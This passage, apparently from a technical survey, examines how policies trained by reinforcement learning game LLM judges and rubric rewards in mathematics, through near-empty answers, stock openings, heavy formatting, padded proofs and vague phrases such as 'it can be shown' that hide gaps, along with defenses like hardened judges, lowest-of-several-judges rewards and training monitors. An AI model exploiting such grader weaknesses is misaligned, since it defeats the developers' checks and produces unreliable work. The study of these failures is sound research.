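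Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses to questions from five datasets, three of them mathematical. Four of the responses were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openings or headings. The table compares the general-purpose models' results with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made of ordinary responses.

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
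|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses barely predicts how often it will accept near-empty ones. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many near-empty ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

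Removing the question from the prompt helped a lot in mathematics. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH benchmark and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems. Perhaps the judge had been solving each problem itself, finding that its own answer matched the answer key, and ignoring the response. That would explain why the Qwen and OpenAI judges were fooled more often on grade-school problems than on the much harder AIME. But Claude and Llama showed the opposite pattern, so this can't be the full explanation.

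Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not help consistently. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Hardening a judge against known triggers

A developer can harden a judge by training it on examples of what it should reject. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller model accepted near-empty responses 0.1% of the time and the larger one 0.8%, although the ten responses used in the test were not in the training data. Both models still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses. The researchers did not train a policy against the hardened judges, so the result doesn't show whether a policy would find other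 responses that fool them.

Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that did include training. Five of ten runs on MATH collapsed when trained against an ordinary judge, mostly into empty responses. Li, Wu and Liu hardened the judge by searching for short strings that flipped its verdict and fine-tuning it to reject them. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. Triggers became harder to find, but a fresh search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

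### A more accurate judge that was easier to fool

Huang and colleagues used a small LLM to recheck every answer that a rule-based checker rejected, in order to recover correct answers rejected for their format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, before any fine-tuning, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the judge to compare answers more accurately raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected.

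Training with the more accurate judge produced a worse policy. At about step 450, the reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy, and that assessment later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. Even at its best, it scored only 55.6% on the benchmarks.

To find out what had changed, Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of trigger on the judges. Openings that vouched for a wrong answer fooled the original judge 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0%. Meaningless text fooled the fine-tuned judge only half as often as the original, but the policy still exploited it. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the fine-tuned judge's greater weakness. Its prompt also included the question, which the original judge's prompt apparently did not, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges are easier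 to fool when they see the question.

The original judge also had many flaws, and accepted 23.6% of responses that contained only empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find these flaws.

xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, held up better. It accepted at most 1.1% of responses for each of the six main types of trigger, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading phrase has more opportunity to steer a judge that reasons in writing. But Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts in the test by Zhao and colleagues and still accepted most near-empty responses, so xVerify's specialized training probably mattered too.

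Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty-symbol responses that Huang and colleagues gave it. The two groups used different prompts, problems and triggers. A low acceptance rate under one prompt is weak evidence of a low rate under another, so a developer needs to test a judge with the prompt they will use in training.

### A layout that made wrong answers pass

A layout can also be a trigger. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a policy that found such a layout by accident while learning to answer short factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, and 15 of the 16 runs looked normal. In the remaining run, Qwen3-4B's score on held-out questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, starting around step 400.

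Su searched the responses for the correct answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the correct answer. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the 95% on the training curve. Judging the same responses five times gave scores between 32% and 34%, which ruled out random variation in the verdicts as the cause of the gap. The responses had unusually many headings, bold phrases and bullet points, and more than half included a section of invented background.

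Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the other models' responses without changing their answers. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. On questions like those used in training, the same reformatting lowered the suspect policy's score from 50.7% to 46.7%, perhaps because its responses already had the layout that worked best. On the other questions, one rewriting model raised the policy's score by 10 points and another lowered it by 1.3. Su doesn't report searching the rewritten responses for the correct answers, so the rewriting may have added some correct facts.

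Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which contained worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether two answers meant the same thing. The exploit has not reappeared since, over many runs. But it had appeared only once under the old prompt, and Su also made the verdicts less random, so the shorter prompt may not fully explain its absence.

GPT-4o seemed almost indifferent to layout in a test that compared pairs of responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models choose between two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and similar formatting. Four of them picked the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs, while GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and human annotators 57%. A judge may therefore ignore layout when it compares two responses but be swayed by it when it marks one response right or wrong. Length influenced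 all five judges less than layout did, although MiniMax saw proof length drift when it trained a policy against a proof judge.

In mathematics, dense notation can have a similar effect. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the scores that judges gave university-level proofs with the density of LaTeX commands in them. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and a statistically insignificant −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the correlations arose only because better proofs use more symbols, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores should have correlated with density too. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.169 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

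### Rephrasing answers to see how much reward remains

A judge that rewards mathematics should give a solution the same score when its wording changes but its content doesn't. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied this test to a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They used its scores to train a small Qwen policy on AIME problems. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%.

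On problems from the following year's AIME, the untrained policy's responses earned an average of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After another model reworded the trained policy's responses, the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that vanished was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't show that the mathematics improved, because the policy was getting almost every problem wrong.

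The same kind of test had found little wrong on ordinary solutions. Rewording changed the scores from a larger process reward model in the same family by only 0.02 on average. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered them by 0.15, a mild penalty for breaking an argument. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size, but it is a reason to repeat the test on the policy's own responses as training proceeds.

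Tiwari and colleagues also trained a policy against a second process reward model, using its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was writing only one stock opening sentence. The sentence contained no mathematical error, so it received the full reward, but the policy's accuracy fell to zero. This reward model had resisted a deliberate search for strings that would raise its scores, yet the policy learned to exploit it through ordinary training.

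Rewording is also risky because a model may repair a flawed proof while tidying it up. For a similar test of proof graders, *Beyond Benchmarks* instructs the rewriting model to keep every claim and computation and never to correct the proof.

### What a proof judge learns from training

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a study led by NVIDIA, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found reasons to doubt that training a judge on expert-graded proofs teaches it mathematics. They trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. They then tested it on competition proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions had the right answer, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have 50% precision.

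| Judge | Precision on proofs | Precision on final answers | Share of right-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 22.9% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained, standard prompt | 54.0% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 57.6% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs. The trained judge accepted far fewer solutions, but any increase in the share of those with the right final answer was within the margin of error. It may have been right to reject some solutions that reached the correct answer by bad reasoning. But a solution with a wrong answer always contains an error, so a judge that had become better at finding errors should have rejected these more selectively.

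Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the judge had mainly become better calibrated and learned to recognize the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications. More broadly, they think current judges often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics. The last row of the table supports the calibration explanation, because a stricter prompt had nearly the same effect as training. The evidence about style is less direct, and the test covered only 19 problems.

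The training data could teach a judge to rely on surface features. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejected every proof about triangles and accepted any other proof with a dividing line between its sections. It judged 65.1% of the test proofs correctly, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The models in the dataset were often wrong about geometry. OpenAI's reasoning models were right more often than the others and also tended to use dividing lines. A judge trained on this data can therefore earn reward by learning to recognize which model wrote a proof.

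### Why nine judges count as about two

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy, since a phrase that fools one might not fool the others. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies with a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

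Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The value of n equals k when the errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and falls to 1 when the judges always err together (φ = 1). Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above about 2.6.

Nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking them to reason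 first made their errors more alike.

Some of these items are ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. A test on choosing the better of two responses gave 1.99. Kohli did not test proofs, where the figure could be different, but the limited evidence from mathematics points the same way. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging different judges' scores was generally no better for picking a proof than using the best judge alone. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 wrong proofs by a weaker model. It accepted seven, and taking a majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem.

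Judges err together partly because they share a preference for length or style, according to *CARE*, a 2026 paper on combining their scores. Majority voting can amplify these errors, because a policy that learns the preferred style wins several votes at once. The method in *CARE* estimates the shared preferences and tries to separate them from response quality. Gupta and Joshi report that it beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the near-empty responses. Kohli had less success with older methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. Neither study trained a policy against the combined score.

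## Rubrics: how partial credit rewards a broken proof

A rubric breaks an LLM judge's decision into smaller questions, such as whether a proof establishes a particular lemma. Partial credit helps in training because a policy working on hard problems may never write a complete proof. But it can also give most of the reward to a proof with a fatal error.

### Adding up separate marks

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge gives it a mark sₖ, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

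R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

A response that meets criteria worth 5 of 7 points earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Each criterion adds its points regardless of the rest of the response. But in a proof, later steps depend on earlier ones and the conclusion depends on all of them, so one invalid step out of seven leaves the theorem unproved.

Suppose a developer believes the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime and writes a rubric for proving it, with 1 point for checking the values from n = 0 to 39, 3 for showing that no prime below 41 divides any value, and 3 for finishing the argument. The false proof does everything but the last part correctly, so it earns 4 out of 7 even from a judge who spots its misuse of the sieve argument. A response that only points out that n = 40 gives 41² earns nothing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports a similar case outside mathematics. On a question that the available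 evidence could not settle, a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than an honest one under a machine-written rubric.

### Four wrong proofs in one group

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small model to write olympiad proofs using 7-point rubrics. One rubric, for a problem about a sequence, gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that the sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats.

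Suppose a policy makes four failed attempts at this problem. Two prove only the inequality and score 1 each. The third assumes that the sequence is bounded, shows that it must then repeat, and scores 2. The fourth proves the inequality and the bound, then finishes with a polished but invalid argument, and scores 5. The mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.64. The last column of the table shows the case where a fifth attempt is correct.

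| Attempt | Score out of 7 | Advantage among the four | Advantage with a correct fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.76 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.76 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.68 | +0.75 |
| 5 (correct) | 7 | – | +1.58 |

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the policy would learn nothing from the four wrong attempts alone. If the group also included the correct attempt, each wrong one would get an advantage of −0.50. The rubric instead gives the best-looking wrong attempt an advantage of +0.75.

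The partial credit may be justified, since the fourth attempt contains a real proof of the bound, which any correct solution of this kind needs. Qu and colleagues chose rubrics to reward such progress. But GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so training reinforces the invalid ending along with the valid beginning.

Qu and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits can outweigh this drawback. Their 4-billion-parameter model's scores on two proof benchmarks rose along with its reward, and on average the finished model beat a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Rubrics don't explain all of this performance, since the researchers had first trained the model to imitate proofs by a much larger one. They also removed problems that the original model never solved and sampled 16 attempts at each of the others. All 16 attempts then failed on only 2% to 3% of problems.

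### Grader errors and rubric errors

The example assumed that the judge applied the rubric correctly. Suppose instead that the fourth attempt's proof of the bound was invalid too, and the judge credited it by mistake. With the 1 point it deserved, the fourth attempt would have received an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1.68, and the third attempt would have received +1.73 instead of −0.15. One wrong mark can reverse which attempts training encourages, as Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric*.

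Cheap LLM judges often give credit for content that is missing. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses to medical questions and deleted whatever a given rubric criterion required, leaving the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full response, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

Better grading would fix these errors, but it can't fix a rubric that omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate the two problems, though in medicine and science, not mathematics. In each field they trained Qwen2.5-7B twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in score had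 to come from the grading.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and counted how many of these credits all three reference models rejected.

| Field | Rejected credits, weak grader | Rejected credits, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

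By the end, most of the credit the policy was learning to earn from the weak grader was undeserved. The grader wrongly credited three kinds of response about equally often: those that met only part of a criterion, those that never stated the required content, and those that offered a related idea instead. A proof judge could make each of these mistakes, for instance by crediting "state and prove the lemma" when the proof only states it.

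To find rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare responses from before and after training. For the medical policy trained with the strong grader, the reference models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

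The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of penalty criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the verdicts without a rubric came from LLMs with their own biases, but the reversal is too large to dismiss as a few grading mistakes.

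A mathematical rubric usually requires a proof of each step, so a careful judge has to check whether the step is valid. Padding should therefore raise scores less than it does in medicine. But rubric writers can list the steps of a known solution far more easily than the false claims a model might make between them.

### Marking schemes for proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts used it to grade the proofs from 0 to 7. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality.

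One 2025 USA olympiad problem asks for a proof that certain polynomials have a non-real root. Its grading scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for the lemma that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct. Giving examples or just naming theorems earns nothing.

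The scheme also caps the score at 5 for a proof with a flawed lemma and at 3 for one that stops after finding the shared zero position. These caps change little, because the earlier checkpoints already add up to 5 and 3. The whole argument depends on the contradiction that the lemma supplies, so a proof without a valid lemma hasn't shown that a non-real root exists, yet it can still earn 71% of the marks.

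The schemes work well as a guide for judges, however. The table shows the average gap between some judges' scores and the experts', in points out of 7.

| Judge | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

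The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did, and only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. Without either, o3 overscored the weakest proofs by an average of 1.7 points. The experts had used the same schemes, so part of the improvement may come from knowing how they had divided the points. o3 agreed less with the experts when it was given a different scheme for the same problem.

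*RefGrader* builds its rubrics from several reference solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the references by method and picks the group closest to the proof being graded. It then breaks that group's solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them and grades the proof. On solutions to two 2025 olympiads, only 32% of the scores from a single prompt without references were within a point of the human grade, while always guessing the most common grade would have been that close 56% of the time.

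Weighted kappa, the agreement measure introduced earlier, was 0.36 for the single prompt. A matching reference solution raised it to 0.42, and a rubric built from that solution raised it to 0.67. The best version awarded points for intermediate results, however the proof reached them, and scored 0.73. Another version gave more points to ideas that are harder to find and scored 0.72. That weighting could also help in training, because easy steps would earn less reward.

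A rubric built from one solution can be unfair to a proof that takes a different approach. Mahdavi and colleagues address this in their grading prompt, which puts mathematical validity ahead of the rubric. The judge must match the steps of a valid alternative proof to equivalent checkpoints in the rubric, and must not deduct points for omitting a step that the proof doesn't need.

This flexibility requires a capable judge. On ProofBench, o3 graded best when it could adapt the rubric, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when told to follow it strictly. Even the best grader in that study, ProofGrader, sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the rubric's structure but made false central claims.

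### The Rubric Reward Model

The strongest case for training with rubrics in mathematics comes from Mang and colleagues, who wanted a reward that would discourage miracle steps. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the faults they had catalogued. A rubric might require a solution to check that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to predict those scores, calling the trained model the Rubric Reward Model.

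They used it to train a policy for 200 steps and compared that policy with the answer-trained one described earlier, which was otherwise trained the same way. The pass rates in the table are for the 2024 AIME.

| Measure | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded by the Rubric Reward Model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | about 58% | about 84% |
| Problems with a right answer and sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
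| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless errors | 67 | 118 |

The verified pass rate more than doubled, and miracle steps fell by 71%. The policy also found more right answers than the one trained specifically to find them, and did better on all four benchmarks tested. Harmless errors increased, probably because longer derivations leave more room for small slips.

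Gemini was used in almost every stage, including the final check on whether the reasoning was sound. This could have favored the policy trained on its preferences, but a comparison with human annotations found no such bias. The Rubric Reward Model was better at finding flawed solutions than an ordinary Qwen3-4B with a list of common faults, but it had also been trained on Gemini's scores. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this training from that of the rubrics. They did not try Gemini as a scorer without rubrics because it would have cost too much.

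The Rubric Reward Model also assigns one score to the whole solution instead of adding up yes-or-no marks, so its success is weak evidence about the additive formula. Of the solutions with right answers that it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning. A policy trained for longer might learn to produce more of these. In the medical experiments of Yang and colleagues, quality peaked at around step 240 and then declined. The two setups differ too much to compare step counts directly, but 200 steps of training may be too few to show the problem.

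### Changing the criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to slow that decline by dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They graded all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. This was meant to reduce how much a policy gains from a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion isn't always there.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure quality on separate benchmarks. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the average score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept.

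The method could misgrade proofs, because failing one criterion may mean the whole argument fails. If the method dropped the criterion for the lemma in the polynomial problem, a proof with a flawed lemma would earn 5 out of 5 at that step.

Fan and Yoon instead revise the criteria as training proceeds. After each stage, their system uses the policy's recent responses to find vague wording and proposes a clearer version. It keeps the change only if grading then agrees better with reference judgments on other cases. A criterion such as "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". For each criterion, the grader also scores separately whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it, and counts only the lowest score. On a set of medical research questions, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with a fixed judge. Because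 the method changes several things at once, that gain doesn't show how much the revisions helped.

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write bad responses that earn full marks and another repair the rubric until it catches them. In one example, a rubric required a definition of convergence but didn't specify what it had to contain, so a wrong definition passed. On two sets of paired mathematics responses, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 83.3% and 86.2% of the time, up from 70.6% and 77.6%. Choosing between two responses is easier than finding every flaw in a proof, but the procedure would suit mathematics well because it searches for responses like fluent false proofs.

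### Making one failure count

Even with these changes, points for easy steps can make up for a missing essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests, mostly in medicine, whether adding up points is itself harmful. Training Qwen3-4B on an ordinary additive rubric raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the rubric's criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss.

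Their full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from one group can still make up for failure in another. To prevent this in a proof, the rubric would have to put every necessary step in the same group, which would bring back a pass-or-fail verdict.

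A simpler fix is to give no credit to any response with a fatal error. *V-Rubrics* (2026) does this for questions about images, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) replaces the score with −1. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses only three grades: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. A mild penalty may have no effect. *RetroChessBench* (2026), which grades proofs about how a chess position arose, caps the reward at 0.90 after a fatal error, but our fourth attempt earned only 0.71, so that cap would not lower its score.

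If all four attempts in the example contained fatal errors and the judge caught them, each would score zero and the policy would learn nothing, even from the progress that partial credit was supposed to reward. Canceling credit for false steps but not for missing ones would preserve some of that reward. An attempt that proved the bound and said the rest was unfinished would keep its 5 points, while one that used a false step to reach the conclusion would lose them.

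Any such rule depends on the judge finding the error. Suppose the judge catches the errors in the first three attempts but misses the one in the fourth. The scores become 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the fourth attempt's advantage rises slightly, from +1.68 to +1.73. This could easily happen, because ProofGrader missed some fatal errors, such as a broken reduction, by treating them as minor gaps in justification.

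## Training a model to please a proof judge

The Chinese company MiniMax trained a model to write proofs using an LLM judge's scores as the reward, and the model learned to write wrong proofs that the judge scored highly. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this M2-series training run and the stricter judging system they built for the next series, M3. MiniMax's blog post, also titled *MaxProof*, gives more of the measurements.

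### The M2 run

In the M2 run, a single judge scored each proof against a rubric. Training looked healthy for several hundred steps. The researchers then compared the judge's scores with those of an independent grader. They counted a proof as a false positive if the training judge gave it at least 0.7 out of 1 and the independent grader gave it at most 0.3.

| Measurement | Early in training | Late in training |
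|---|---|---|
| False positives, as a share of all proofs | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Visible length of a proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs opening with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs opening with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Features such as numbered step headings and a "Verification" section also spread to 70–80% of proofs, even where they made no sense. Chen and colleagues think length helped because a long proof matches more of the rubric's keywords and hides gaps better. The model also began writing "it can be shown" or "after simplification" in place of the hardest part of the argument. The judge rarely flagged these gaps, because the surrounding text was correct and contained the expected terms. The judge's errors were exploitable because the same habits worked on one problem after another.

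The 8.0% is a share of all the proofs, including those the judge scored low. Errors were far more common among the proofs it scored highest. Chen and colleagues examined 30 proofs with perfect scores from steps 200 to 250. The independent grader rated 17% of them correct, 50% partially correct and 33% incorrect. It gave them an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training judge.

### Wrong proofs with full marks

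One of the perfect scores went to a solution to a different problem. The original problem is to determine whether copies of a four-square tile can cover a rectangular floor so that every unit square lies under the same number of tiles. The tile's shape appears in a figure that the model was not given. The model considered several shapes and solved the problem for the 2 × 2 square because it led to a neat answer. It ruled out some of the other shapes with the phrase "checked via dual-colorings and system analysis" but showed no such analysis. The independent grader gave the solution 0.1.

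Another proof was about "unlucky" numbers, which are whole numbers that do not equal (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) for any whole numbers x and y greater than 1. The contest question, as it appears in AoPS's *2010 All-Russian Olympiad* (2019), is whether there are finitely or infinitely many. The model's answer of infinitely many was correct, but its proof included the false claim that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. The only justification given at the decisive step was that simplifying the equation "leads to contradictions". A counterexample is 15², which equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

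The independent grader rejected this proof too, but its counterexample, 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), was wrong because the right-hand side is 8. The square of every prime is unlucky, including 9, so there are infinitely many unlucky numbers. Chen and colleagues repeat the mistake when they argue that a simple check of 9 would have exposed the proof.

They also reproduce a second false refutation, this one of a solution to a 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Six boxes in a row each hold one coin. One kind of move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next. The other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The problem asks whether these moves can empty the first five boxes and leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last. The model answered yes, mostly because it had found nothing that would prevent this, which is not a proof.

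The independent grader gave it 0.05 and gave the answer as no, on the grounds that a weighted sum of the coins always keeps the same remainder on division by 2011. But moving from the first box to the second changes that sum by 3. Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem, shows in *A problem from IMO 2010* that the answer is yes. Zantema builds up far too many coins in the fourth box, discards the surplus one at a time by swapping two empty boxes, and then doubles what is left twice to reach the exact number.

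The grader rejected both invalid proofs but confidently gave false reasons, so the 17% and 8.0% figures would be more convincing if human mathematicians had confirmed them. The changes in length and layout don't depend on the grader, and they support MiniMax's account of what went wrong.

### Taking the lowest score

When training M3, MiniMax put proofs through several steps before assigning a reward. Simple rules gave zero to proofs that were empty, too long, full of repeated text or mixed with unfinished hidden reasoning. Another model then rewrote the remaining proofs in a standard format, removing stock openings, step headings and verification sections, which should make the reward depend less on layout.

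Three judges, built from two different models, then score the rewritten proof in parallel. Two follow a rubric, and the third looks for errors without one. The reward is the lowest of the three scores, so a proof can't succeed merely by matching the rubric.

Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong proof 2.7% of the time, but at least one would reject a correct proof 27.1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the rates would stay at 30% and 10%. Real judges' errors tend to be correlated, so their rates fall in between.

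MiniMax deliberately accepts the extra false negatives because rejecting a correct proof usually loses only one useful attempt among many, whereas accepting a wrong proof gives the policy an error to imitate. The arithmetic experiments described earlier support this reasoning.

Experts who reviewed M3's olympiad solutions found that it solved three fairly routine problems correctly but through exhaustive case analysis, without reaching the main idea. Chen and colleagues think the strict reward taught the model to write whatever was easiest to defend.

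MiniMax also discards any group of proofs whose scores are too close together. Suppose three proofs score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.72. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the fourth proof gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A 0.02 difference between judge scores is probably noise, but without the filter, training would treat the fourth proof as a clear success.

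To detect new exploits, MiniMax tracks nine signals during training, including length, repeated openings, vague phrases and the gap between training and evaluation scores. Gupta and Joshi report some evidence that outside monitoring can work. In experiments with biases planted in a judge, an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited those biases.

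The full judging system takes seconds to tens of seconds per proof, so MiniMax trained M3 to imitate it. 70% of the training reward depends on describing the same errors as the original judges and 30% on reaching a similar verdict, so guessing the verdict alone brings little reward. The resulting judge takes hundreds of milliseconds per proof.

### What M3's olympiad scores show

M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA olympiad, above the human gold-medal threshold on both. Those scores depended on a long search for each problem. With a single attempt, M3 scored 27 and 26.

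The search starts with 32 proofs. M3 checks each proof four times and keeps the lowest score. It then picks four promising proofs and revises each twice, once by fixing the reported errors and once by trying a different route. This can continue for up to ten rounds, so M3 may write 112 proofs and check them 448 times for one problem. The search stops early only if at least two proofs have perfect scores, because one perfect score might be a false positive. Finally, M3 compares the top four proofs in pairs to choose a winner.

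The checking prompt requires M3 to separate what is written in the proof from what M3 has inferred, so that it doesn't complete an unfinished argument and then give the proof credit for it. MiniMax reports that this instruction, which addresses the gap-filling described earlier, produced some of the largest gains.

Ten of the twelve final proofs scored 7 out of 7, and the experts considered all ten complete and correct. This is good evidence that the whole search can find correct proofs, but ten proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if a quarter of the proofs selected this way were wrong, a random sample of ten would all be correct about 6% of the time.

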